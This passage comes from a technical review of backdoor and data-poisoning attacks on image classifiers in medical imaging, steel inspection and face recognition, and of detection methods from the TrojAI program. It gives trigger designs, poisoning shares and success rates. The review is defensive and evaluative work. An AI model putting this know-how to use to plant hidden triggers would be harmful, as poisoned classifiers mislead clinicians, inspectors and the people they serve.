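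Squares from one to four pixels wide all worked. With the three-pixel square in the center of the image, the network gave the chosen disease a probability of at least 0.9 in 99.8% of stamped images that did not show the disease. With the square in random positions, the figure was 99.1%.

The control results show how much such figures depend on the threshold. Without poisoning, the success rate was 26.8% at a threshold of 0.9 and 57.4% at 0.6, and it varied widely between seeds. For the three-pixel square, poisoning therefore accounts for about 73 percentage points at the stricter threshold but only 42.5 at the looser one. The control rates may be high partly because Nwadike and colleagues report the highest value from any pass through the training data, which could come from one unusual pass. A developer should instead test the version of the model she would release, at the threshold the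 clinic would use.

The three-pixel backdoor barely changed the network's performance on clean images. The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking of images with and without a disease. On clean images, the backdoored network scored 0.851 and the control 0.846. The backdoored network scored 0.852 when 0.1% of the test images had the square, but only 0.761 when 10% did. A hospital that monitors only overall performance would therefore be unlikely to notice an attacker who rarely used the trigger.

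This experiment is a weak guide to real risk because it poisoned 40% of the images. In such a collection, that is tens of thousands of images, which an attacker who controls the database could poison but one who contributes a few scans could not. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) tested much smaller shares on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of very small chest X-rays. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 98.9% of stamped test images from outside the target class, and with 10% it succeeded on all of them. The experiment included an unpoisoned control and five seeds per setting, so its design is a better one for developers to copy.

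*Poisoned Lung* compares three kinds of mark: a patch of pixels, a smooth warp of the whole image, and a change to the image's frequency components. It finds that a model with any of these backdoors can still perform well overall. It also includes control tests of whether the model responds specifically to the intended trigger. A developer can run such a test by adding a different mark of similar size. If that mark works equally well, the model may be reacting to any disturbance in the image.

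Nwadike and colleagues suggest that heat maps of the areas that influenced a prediction could help radiologists spot an attack, since the highlighted area moved toward the square when it was present. But a network designed to be interpretable can still have a backdoor. *Birds look like cars* (2025) planted one in such a network, using skin-lesion photographs and bone X-rays. Four marks, placed in random corners, changed the prediction about 85% of the time.

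### A backdoor that survives retraining

Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, attacked COVID-Net, an open-source network that classifies chest X-rays as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. They split its data in half and used the first half, 6,978 training images, to plant the backdoor. They added a light square five pixels wide to the lower right of 698 of these images, each 480 by 480 pixels, gave them all the attacker's chosen label, and trained the existing network further. To simulate an innocent user, they then retrained the poisoned network on 6,980 clean X-rays from the other half.

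| Attacker's chosen label | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Attack success after poisoning | Clean accuracy after clean retraining | Attack success after clean retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.7% | 99.3% | 91.3% | 80.7% |
| Pneumonia | 78.7% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19 | 87.3% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 73.3% |

These success rates include the third of test images that already belong to the chosen class, so a perfect model that ignored the square would score 33%. Each test set had 150 images, 50 per class. For the label "normal", 80.7% is 121 images, of which at most 50 were really normal, so the attack still worked on at least 71 of the other 100. By the same calculation, the weakened backdoors still worked on at least 40% of images from the other classes for pneumonia and 60% for COVID-19.

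The poisoning was easier to detect before the clean retraining. After the three attacks, accuracy was 6 to 16 points below the original COVID-Net model's 94.3%, and the networks tended to mistake some unmarked COVID-19 images for pneumonia, which a per-class check would probably have revealed. Some of the loss may have come from the extra training itself, and an unpoisoned control would have separated that effect from the poisoning's. The clean retraining brought accuracy back to between 90.7% and 96.0%, high enough for a user to trust the model.

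Matsuo and Takemoto also tried an attack in which the wrong label given to a stamped image depended on its true class. It succeeded 86.7% of the time at first and, according to their text, about 10% of the time after retraining on clean images. Their table appears to swap the success rate and the accuracy after retraining; the success rate was probably 11.3% and the accuracy 86.7%. A model that misclassifies 13.3% of clean images would make that many errors even without a backdoor.

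The results mean that the clinic with weekly updates can't rely on a few clean batches to remove a backdoor. Each batch is much smaller than the set Matsuo and Takemoto used for retraining, so retraining on it could well have a weaker effect. Going back to a model from before the poisoning is safer, if the clinic has kept one and can tell when the poisoning began.

### False labels and altered images in steel inspection

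In steel inspection, false labels did far more harm than altered images. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Finland's VTT research center, tested both on a model trained with images from the steel industry. The simulated attacker could aim to make the model misjudge how critical a defect is, estimate its size wrongly, or miss it altogether. False labels could cause significant errors in size and criticality with less than 12% of the training data compromised. Altered images had little effect on accuracy even when the researchers poisoned more than half of the images in a class.

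The model was an object detector, which draws a box around each defect and assigns the box a class, whereas a classifier gives one answer for the whole image. A detector's training labels include the position and size of each box as well as its class, so an attacker has more to falsify. If an attacker shrinks the labeled boxes around long scratches, the model learns to draw smaller boxes around them.

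That is probably the main reason for the difference. When an altered image has a correct label, the detector can still learn from whatever part of the defect remains visible, and it also has the unaltered images to learn from. Moderate damage to some images may even work like data augmentation.

The two percentages are also shares of different totals, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. The 12% refers to the whole training set, while "more than half" refers to one class. If a class makes up a tenth of the images, half of it is only 5% of the training set.

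A third possibility is that accuracy is the wrong measure for some image attacks, since a backdoor shows up only on marked test images. But arbitrary marks on correctly labeled images often fail to create a backdoor, as the *Narcissus* experiments found. Trigger attacks on detectors often change the labels as well as the images, as do all four attacks on Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning* page. In one, the attacker adds a trigger inside the boxes of source-class objects and relabels them as the target class.

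The steel result is therefore weak evidence that industrial inspection systems resist backdoors. *When cyberattacks cross the physical divide* (2026), from the French research institute CEA-List, describes a poisoned model for monitoring structures that worked normally on ordinary data. When the researchers placed a particular object on the structure, the model missed a real defect in over 80% of cases.

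A mill could use the same four versions of the training data as the clinic, altering the same number of defects in each, to see whether the labels, the marks or the combination caused the harm. It would need a separate measure for each of the attacker's aims. For missed defects, it would measure the share of real defects without a matching box. For size, it would measure the average change in the estimated size of the same defects when the mark is present, and compare that with the change in the control model. If false labels turn out to be the main danger, as in the Nordic study, having a second person review label changes would help more than searching the images for strange marks.

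### What standard collections leave out

Estimates of attack success in health care often rest on results from other kinds of image. The review *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* gives success rates of 70–95% for convolutional networks in medical imaging with 100 to 500 poisoned images. That range comes from laboratory tests that used some medical data but mainly variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, which contain everyday photographs.

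Tests on a standard image collection can understate or overstate the risk to an application's own images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* reports that poisoning 1% of the data gave an attack success rate of 98.9% on X-rays and 91.7% on CIFAR-10, so the standard collection slightly understated the risk. The paper's detector separated poisoned from clean X-rays almost perfectly but had a blind spot on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, where the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. A developer who had tested the detector on only one collection would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

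Real collections are also unbalanced, unlike CIFAR-10, which affects how visible an attack is. Only 258 of the 6,978 images that Matsuo and Takemoto used for poisoning showed COVID-19. When they labeled all their stamped images "COVID-19", they added about 670 false cases, which more than tripled the class. Anyone who counted the labels would have noticed. Labeling the same images "normal" would have added only about 300 to a class of 3,983. The developer can make these counts on her own data before training.

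Shrinking an image before training can also erase a watermark. Suppose a clinic shrinks X-rays from 2,000 pixels wide to 200. A stamp five pixels wide on the original becomes half a pixel wide and may disappear, while the same stamp added after shrinking stays clear. The developer should add the mark at the point where an attacker could, then run the clinic's normal preprocessing. She should also keep all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, because a network may classify a patient's X-rays more accurately if it was trained on others from the same patient. The collection that Nwadike and colleagues used has between three and four X-rays per patient on average.

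An application's own dataset is often small. If an attack fails on all 50 stamped test images, its true success rate against that model could still be as high as 6%. The attack could also have failed because of a mistake in its code. Running the same code on CIFAR-10 is an easy way to check, because many published results are available for comparison.

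## Marks in real photographs: accidental watermarks and physical triggers

In most of the tests so far, software pasted the mark into the images. Real photographs already contain marks, such as photographers' credits and company names, and a classifier can come to rely on them without any attacker. An attacker can also use a real object as a trigger, which will appear at a different angle and in different light in each photograph. Testing only with a pasted stamp can mislead a developer in both cases.

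### A source tag on horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarizes the statistics of small image regions. Both recognized horses accurately. The researchers computed heat maps showing how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

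Tests on edited photographs confirmed the problem. Cutting out the tag lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The tag worked as a trigger, although nobody had planted it and the labels were correct. The Fisher vector classifier learned the tag from only a fifth of the horse photographs, whereas an arbitrary stamp had to appear on 70% of the target class in the *Narcissus* experiments. The neural network did not rely on the tag, so the share of images that must carry a mark for it to become a trigger can depend heavily on the type of classifier.

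The neural network had a different shortcut. It accepted only square images, so software padded the borders of the others, and on airplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's predictions. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked at heat maps one at a time, and found it only with a program that grouped similar maps. So a developer's own preprocessing can create a mark that is absent from the original files.

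### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Many photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle, typically the name of a carton factory or its contact person. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested how far classifiers rely on it. They put a transparent watermark of Chinese characters meaning "shortcut" at the center of every ImageNet validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. They used different wording from the carton photographs because they had found that the presence of such a watermark mattered more than its content.

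None of the validation cartons originally had the watermark. ResNet-50 recognized only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images overall, which is what one would expect if it had learned to look for the text. Adding the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points and lowered its overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average loss across all the models tested was 10.7 points. Some of the results, with changes in percentage points:

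| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in overall accuracy | Change in average probability of "carton" | Change in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14, pretrained on ImageNet without labels | 86.9% | −3.5 | +0.43 | +30 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14, pretrained on 3.6 billion images | 88.5% | −3.1 | +0.35 | +18 |
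| CLIP ViT-L/14, not retrained on ImageNet | 76.5% | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |

The drop in overall accuracy is a poor measure of how strongly a model links the watermark to cartons. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.4 points, but its average probability of "carton" hardly rose, so nearly all its new errors must have been other classes. The watermark may have obscured the object. A developer who adds a mark to test images should record which classes the model predicts more often, as well as how many answers become wrong. The carton figures also come from only 50 images, so CLIP's 12-point gain amounts to six images.

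*Mark My Words* (2023) reports that Chinese watermarks affect many ImageNet classes besides cartons, and that all the networks it examined were sensitive to them. It also warns that a new model built on one of these networks can inherit the sensitivity. Leaving out the features that responded most strongly to watermarks reduced the problem with little loss of accuracy.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

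Li and colleagues tried to reduce ResNet-50's reliance on the watermark by retraining its last layer on altered images. They also measured its reliance on backgrounds, using pictures in which the background no longer matched the object.

| Images used to retrain the last layer | Accuracy lost to the watermark | Accuracy gained on cartons | Accuracy lost to changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 25.4 points | 30 points | 5.19 points |
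| Images with random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 5.34 |
| Images with altered textures | 25.9 | 36 | 5.66 |
| Images with altered backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 4.67 |
| All three, with a separate last layer for each | 6.2 | 10 | 3.82 |

Training with randomly added watermarks worked well against the watermark. The side effects mentioned in the paper's title were small on ImageNet. The difference between 30 and 36 points on cartons is three images, and the background loss rose by only 0.15 points after this training.

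The evidence is much stronger in the paper's artificial data set, UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object matched the type of car in 95% of training images. With ordinary training, a misleading background reduced accuracy by 15.4 points and a misleading object by 11.0. After the researchers balanced the training data by object, a misleading object no longer reduced accuracy, but a misleading background reduced it by 60.2 points.

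*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) found a smaller effect with a mark that a developer might encounter. The researchers pasted birds onto land and water scenes and added a semi-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark. The type of bird matched the background 95% of the time and the watermark 90% of the time. Training a ResNet-50 not to rely on the background lowered its accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training it not to rely on the watermark lowered its accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. These are averages over five seeds. A developer who has trained a model not to rely on one cue should therefore retest it on the others.

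### Newer models that read text

A model that learned from pictures and captions may respond to the meaning of the words in a watermark. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) adapted ImageNet-W to ten classes, using English class names as watermarks. They kept three pretrained networks frozen and trained a small classifier on top of each. Writing "husky" across pictures of cats lowered accuracy by 42% with CLIP and 16% with SigLIP, both of which had learned from captions. Accuracy did not change with DINOv2, which had learned from images alone. When "church" was written across pictures of goldfish, the losses were 24% with CLIP, 12% with SigLIP and 0% with DINOv2.

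These figures reflect more than accidental weakness, because Zaigrajew and colleagues trained the small classifiers on images watermarked with their correct class names, to make the classifiers more sensitive. They also selected pairs of class and watermark that caused large losses. Still, all three classifiers had this training, so DINOv2's result suggests that the pretrained network matters. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found a similar difference using a logo instead of captions. Adding the logo to every picture lowered CLIP's accuracy on a truck-classification task from 85.0% to 80.5%, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which had learned without text, relied on the truck itself.

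### TrojAI's search for natural trojans

An attacker may be able to find a weakness in a clean model that works much like a backdoor. TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, studied these weaknesses because its detectors sometimes flagged clean models as backdoored. In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues describe three studies of them and call them natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities.

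The first study looked for clean models that at most half of the competing teams had classified correctly, judging each team by its best detector. These models made up 4 to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and there were only one or two in each of the other three. They tended to have more adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on slightly altered inputs to make it harder to fool. But the pattern did not hold in every round, and detectors correctly classified many other models with the same settings. A detector might also flag a clean model because it differs from the models used to build the detector, so being hard to classify is not evidence that a model has a weakness.

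The second study tested for weaknesses directly, using traffic-sign classifiers from Round 11. For each model, the researchers computed patches designed to make it misclassify signs in a consistent way. They used patches of three sizes, placed them either on the sign or in the top right corner of the 256-by-256-pixel image, and repeated each attack with five random seeds.

The largest corner patches, 48 pixels wide, worked well on both clean and poisoned models, apparently because the models treated the patch as the main sign. With patches 16 pixels wide, the typical success rate was below 20%, though some models were much more vulnerable. Patches covering 5 to 15% of the sign, about the size of TrojAI's planted triggers, worked better than small corner patches.

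On some poisoned models, the search had rediscovered the planted backdoor. Among small on-sign patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time, 73% of those aimed at a class with a planted trigger produced the same wrong answer as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. When the researchers left out patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models had similar success rates. None of the remaining small patches on signs seems to have exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. (The report's sentence giving the 80% limit appears to be missing a "not".)

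The content of the patch mattered too. Plain black and random-noise patches had no effect in the corner at any size. On the sign itself, small patches of noise or of an unfamiliar sign had success rates below 10% in almost every case. Black patches sometimes did better, but the computed patches always did best. An arbitrary stamp is therefore a poor test for existing weaknesses, because a clean model can be unaffected by it and still be vulnerable to a patch designed for that model.

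Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the program's detection scores. The patch tests are only indirect evidence for this, since Round 11 had just one candidate from the first study among its 108 clean models. The tests can't show whether the clean models that misled detectors in other rounds were unusually vulnerable.

A third, exploratory study looked for shortcuts that are not patches at all. The researchers trained a classifier on satellite images and compared its error rates for the same class under different conditions, such as time of day, cloud cover and location. With error rates p and p′ in groups of n and n′ images, and p* for the error rate in both groups together, they calculated

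S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

A score far from zero means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For military facilities, the most extreme score for time of day was −14.3, comparing images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with the rest. But the score depends on the number of images as well as the size of the difference. Error rates of 33% and 30% give a score of 4.6 with 10,000 images in each group, but only 1.0 with 500. The calculation also treats conditions such as time and place as independent, although satellites may pass over different regions at different hours. A developer can use the method to find groups of images to examine more closely, but should check the difference in error rates before calling an extreme score a vulnerability.

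Other work suggests that exploitable weaknesses are common in clean models. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, while scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. They guided their search by 20 known types of attack, so the count includes many kinds of weakness besides small stamps.

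### Show every mark to the control model

Comparison with a control model matters most when a classifier may already respond to the mark. Suppose a packaging classifier's control model assigns 1% of unmarked images from other classes to "carton", but 35% of the same images when a transparent company name is added. An existing shortcut then accounts for 34 percentage points of the attack success rate, and a developer who didn't test the control model on marked images would wrongly attribute those points to poisoning.

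The shortcut needs fixing regardless of the poisoning test's result, because an attacker can exploit it without touching the training data. Before poisoning any data, the developer can look for such shortcuts by adding each planned mark to a few hundred test images and counting the control model's predictions by class.

An existing shortcut can also make poisoning look less effective than it is. If a source tag already appears on many horse photographs, a simulation that uses the same tag to make the classifier label pictures as cars has to overcome the tag's link to horses. A lower success rate would be weak evidence of how the classifier would respond to a new mark. The developer should search the training data for existing copies of the mark and, if she finds any, repeat the simulation with a mark that is new to the data.

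If she computes a patch for the poisoned model, she should search just as thoroughly for a patch for the control model and compare the best patch for each. Showing the control model the poisoned model's patch is not enough, because the TrojAI results show that clean models can be vulnerable to patches of their own.

### Sunglasses, stickers and earrings

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested real-world triggers in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* by photographing ten volunteers with and without seven objects on their faces or heads. They took 3,205 pictures with a phone, indoors and outdoors, including 535 with no trigger object. They then retrained the last two layers of three face-recognition networks. As in BadNets, they labeled photographs of people wearing the trigger object with the name of one target person.

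In the main comparison, poisoned photographs made up 25% of the training set. That is about 143 pictures added to 428 clean ones. The researchers used each volunteer in turn as the target person and averaged the results. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then clean accuracy:

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored dot stickers | 100% / 98% | 98% / 90% | 96% / 90% |
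| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 92% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 93% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 95% / 97% | 81% / 94% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 98% / 94% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% / 92% | 58% / 89% | 85% / 63% |

Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is true of VGG16 for every object except the earrings. All three networks were 99 to 100% accurate without poisoning, so dots and tattoos lowered ResNet50's accuracy by about 9 points. A developer who compared the poisoned ResNet50 with a control model would notice the drop.

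The networks without a backdoor had an average attack success rate of 10%. Each photograph gets exactly one of ten names, so the average over all ten target people must be 10% whatever the network has learned. The spread between target people is more informative. It was at most about one percentage point, so the networks did not name any volunteer unusually often.

Earrings failed because of their position, not their size, since tattoos about as small worked well. Heat maps showed that the network relied mainly on the center of the face, even when it had been poisoned with earrings. The researchers then moved the objects by digital editing and retrained VGG16. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with the earrings on the face, compared with 69% off it. Moving the object off the face lowered the success rate from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

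Clean accuracy also fell to between 90% and 93% when the objects were off the face. If a network makes little use of the area around a mark, it probably has to fit the false names by changing how it recognizes faces, and so misidentifies more people. Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of networks already specialized in faces. A network trained from random weights might learn to use earrings more readily.

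In a second test, closer to the position of an outside contributor, the attacker supplied photographs of the ten volunteers, a quarter of them poisoned, to a training set that also included 65 public figures, one of whom was the target. Sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but dots fell to 85% and white tape to 68%. In a small test on objects instead of faces, a yellow smiley sticker succeeded more than 90% of the time once 10% of the training images were poisoned.

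### From the screen to the camera

An attacker may not need photographs of the real object to plant a physical trigger. When Wenger and colleagues digitally added sunglasses or a bandana to the training images, people wearing the real objects set off the backdoor about as often as digital copies did. Digitally added objects can therefore be good enough for the training images in a simulation.

Other experiments show that this does not hold for every trigger. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which object detectors trained with pasted triggers responded poorly to real ones, for example on traffic signs. In road tests for *Detector Collapse* (2024), fixed-pattern triggers became much less effective as the camera's angle and distance changed. The researchers then trained with varied, computer-generated pictures of a basketball, and a real basketball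 set off the backdoor. In tests with printed stickers, *BadCLIP++* (2026) found that the BadNets trigger became far less effective when the sticker was at an angle or the target was off-center.

One possible reason for the difference is that sunglasses and bandanas are large and always sit in roughly the same place on a face, while a sticker on a road sign may cover only a few pixels from a distance. The viewing angle changes the sticker's shape, and lighting and printing change its colors. A simulation that always pastes the same pixels in the same corner can therefore overestimate the risk from a real sticker. According to Abbasi and colleagues, making a trigger harder to see often makes it less resistant to physical changes. This fragility doesn't protect against an overlay used only in training, as in Poison Frogs, because the attacker can submit those images as files.

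A digital test can also underestimate the risk. JPEG compression may erase a one-pixel stamp but leave a pair of sunglasses easy to recognize. Wenger and colleagues blurred their test photographs, compressed them and added noise, without changing the training data. The bandana and sunglasses often still triggered the attack, even when the damage noticeably lowered the network's accuracy on photographs without a trigger. With some smaller objects, the attack success rate and this accuracy fell together. Poor image quality is therefore not a dependable defense, especially if it harms the classifier more than the trigger.

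The trigger's position also needs testing. Dunnett and colleagues note that earlier attacks on object detectors used a single trigger position and often a fixed size. They also found that the usual attack success rate can be misleading for detectors, which may draw two boxes around one object. Under an older attack, detectors reported the false class for over 99% of marked objects but still reported the true class for 45% to 76% of them.

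A developer can separate these effects by training one model with pasted marks and another with photographs of the real object, then testing both on pasted and real marks. She should also test the control model on all the same images. She should photograph the real object at several distances and angles and in different light, keep some of those conditions out of training, and report results for each condition separately. Thirty frames from one short video are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than 30 pictures from separate sessions.

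The developer may not have to take many new photographs for training. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a way to search existing photo collections for objects that often appear alongside the things a model classifies. Relabeling some of the photographs that contain such an object turns it into a physical trigger, and models trained this way behaved like ones trained on specially collected pictures. The developer still needs photographs from her own cameras to test whether the trigger works where she will use the classifier.

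Physical triggers are also harder to find in a finished model. Wenger and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion program, on models backdoored with the six effective objects. It flagged 60% of the models with dot stickers and 30% of those with white tape, but only 10% of those with sunglasses and none with tattoos or bandanas. The program looks for unusually small changes that flip a model's answers, and a bandana is a large change. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) searched instead for natural-looking objects, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The true trigger was among their method's top five suggestions 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

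## TrojAI: inspecting finished models for hidden triggers

Developers who buy or download a trained classifier usually can't repeat its training, so they have to inspect the finished model. Neural Cleanse, an early tool for this, missed every tattoo and bandana in the face-recognition tests by Wenger and colleagues. IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2020, tested many later tools.

The program assumed that an outside party had trained the model and that the buyer had to decide whether to trust it. Reese and colleagues also describe an attacker who downloads an open model, plants a backdoor by training it further, and uploads it again under a similar name.

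### How the program tested detectors

Test teams from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and several research laboratories built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Roughly 6,800 were image classifiers. The others included object detectors, language models, malware detectors and agents that move through simulated worlds.

The program ran in rounds. In a typical round, the testers published some of the models as training material and kept a test set and a holdout set secret. Research teams built detectors from the published models and submitted them as software packages. NIST ran each package on the hidden models, with no internet connection, and recorded its estimated probability that each model had a backdoor. The first image round, in June 2020, came with 1,000 published models. Later rounds had fewer, and some had just one clean and one backdoored model,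 which is closer to what a buyer has.

At first, the main score was cross-entropy, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the early target was half of that. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor scores 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it 99.9% scores 6.9. Teams therefore spent much of their time adjusting probabilities instead of improving detection, and the program switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one.

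### Triggers that work only under certain conditions

For the early image rounds, the testers pasted computer-generated traffic signs onto street photographs. The usual trigger was a colored polygon on the sign or in the background, and the poisoned images had false labels. Other triggers were "Instagram" filters that changed the color of the whole picture, for example to sepia. *Explaining poisoned AI models* (Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues, 2025) compares the polygon trigger to a sticky note on a real sign.

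Many of the triggers worked only under certain conditions:

| Type of trigger | When the model gives the attacker's answer |
|---|---|
| Global | The mark is on an image of any class |
| Class-conditional | The mark is on an image of one source class |
| Spatial | The mark is in one place, such as the lower left of the sign |
| Spectral | The mark has one particular color |

A single model could have up to four triggers. In some cases, one trigger made the model label images of one class as a second class, and a different trigger made it label them as a third.

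To plant a class-conditional trigger, the testers also put the polygon on signs of other classes and left those labels correct. The polygon alone then no longer predicted the false label, so the network had to learn the combination of polygon and class.

A developer who tests with a single stamp can easily miss such triggers. Suppose a classifier for 20 kinds of sign has a backdoor that makes it label stop signs as speed-limit signs when a red polygon is at the lower left. If she happens to choose that polygon and position and stamps 100 test images of every class, all 100 stop signs fail. But they make up only 5% of the 2,000 stamped images, and she could mistake that for ordinary error. With a blue polygon, or a red one at the top right, she might see no failures. She should therefore report results for each source class separately and repeat the test with several colors and positions.

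Her own pipeline may likewise learn a global stamp but not a conditional one. She can test this in a simulated attack by adding correctly labeled, stamped images of other classes to the poisoned set, as the TrojAI testers did. Those images count toward the poisoning budget, since an attacker would have to alter them too.

### Weight analysis

The first family of detectors uses only the model's weights, without running the model on images. The developer collects reference models known to be clean or backdoored and reduces each one to a list of numbers. These may be simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, spread and largest value, or singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. She then trains a small classifier on these lists to separate the two groups and applies it to the model she is inspecting.

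One TrojAI method uses the weights themselves. It subtracts the weights of a reference model, rescales the result, and keeps the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the two groups. Within those blocks it keeps the 1,000 most informative weights. With θ for the list of remaining weights, the probability of a backdoor is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·θ + b))

where w and b are numbers fitted to the reference models. On the traffic-sign models of September 2022, this method reached an AUC of 0.99. Another team's detector, which used histograms of weights and singular values, reached only 0.68 in the same round.

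Comparing weights directly works best when the models started from the same pretrained network. Two networks trained from random weights can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so the thousandth weight in one does not correspond to the thousandth in the other. Sorting the weights in each block by size is a crude remedy. On randomly initialized models from a 2022 detection contest, sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. These figures are averages over several trials, each with only about 25 held-out models.

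The same researchers trained 400 small Fashion-MNIST classifiers, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. With sorting, 20 reference models were enough for an AUC above 0.95. In some tests, a detector trained on one trigger detected the other with an AUC of 0.99.

Simulated poisoning is therefore useful even for a model the developer did not train. The poisoned and control models from her own tests can serve as the reference set, provided they have the same network design as the inspected model and, if possible, the same starting weights.

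A simpler check needs no reference models. In the last layer, each class has a row of weights, which the network multiplies by the image's features to get that class's score. In most common designs, the features are never negative. A global trigger has to give the target class the highest score in any image, which tends to leave unusually large positive weights in the target's row. The developer adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test to the sums, dividing the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbor by the full range. If five classes have sums of 9.8, 10.1, 10.2, 10.4 and 14.6, then Q is 4.2/4.8, or 0.88. For five values, chance alone would produce a Q above 0.71 only about 5% of the time. A class-conditional trigger only has to make the target outscore one source class, so the target's sum would probably stand out less.

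Weight analysis is fast, but it becomes less reliable as models grow, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a backdoor in a large network. In an object-detection round in February 2023, the method that had scored 0.99 on traffic signs scored 0.52, close to guessing. Weight analysis also gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, so a developer who confronts her supplier has no trigger to show as evidence.

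### Trigger inversion

The second family tries to reconstruct the trigger. The developer needs some clean images and a model whose gradients she can compute, which means having the weights. She picks a possible target class t and searches for a mark that makes the model assign all her images to t while covering as little of them as possible. Neural Cleanse writes this as

min over m, p of Σ L(f((1 − m)·x_i + m·p), t) + λ‖m‖₁

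Here x_i is a clean image and p is the pattern of the mark. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel unchanged and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The loss L is small when the model f assigns the marked image to t. The last term adds up the mask's values, so a larger mark increases the total, and λ sets the balance between a small loss and a small mark.

The search starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern and adjusts both a little at a time, much as training adjusts weights. The developer repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes of the resulting masks. A large enough mark can push images into almost any class, but a planted trigger can push them into its target class with very few pixels.

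Suppose the masks for nine of ten classes cover 55, 58, 60, 61, 62, 64, 66, 67 and 70 pixels, and the tenth covers 9. The median of all ten is 61.5, and the typical distance from it (the median absolute deviation) is 4. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. The tenth mask is nearly nine standard deviations below the median, far beyond the usual limit of two, so its pattern is the suspected trigger.

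Conditional triggers make the search much longer. If the mark works on only one source class, the developer has to search every pair of source and target, which for 20 classes means 380 searches instead of 20. She also can't stop early and keep the smallest mask. In one TrojAI model, the mask for the true target class stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of optimization. K-Arm, a method from the Purdue University team, works mostly on whichever class looks most promising, judged by how small its mask is and how fast it is shrinking, but occasionally tries the others. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with two earlier programs, one of them Neural Cleanse.

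The formula also assumes a small mark, but a trigger such as a sepia filter changes every pixel. The FeatureRE method therefore adds limits on how a trigger can change the network's internal features. UNICORN searches for a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern. Both can recover some triggers that are not compact patches. SRI International's TopoTrigger instead improves the search for patches by favoring marks in one connected piece. It produces several different candidates, and a second classifier evaluates them by shape, color and effect on the model's predictions.

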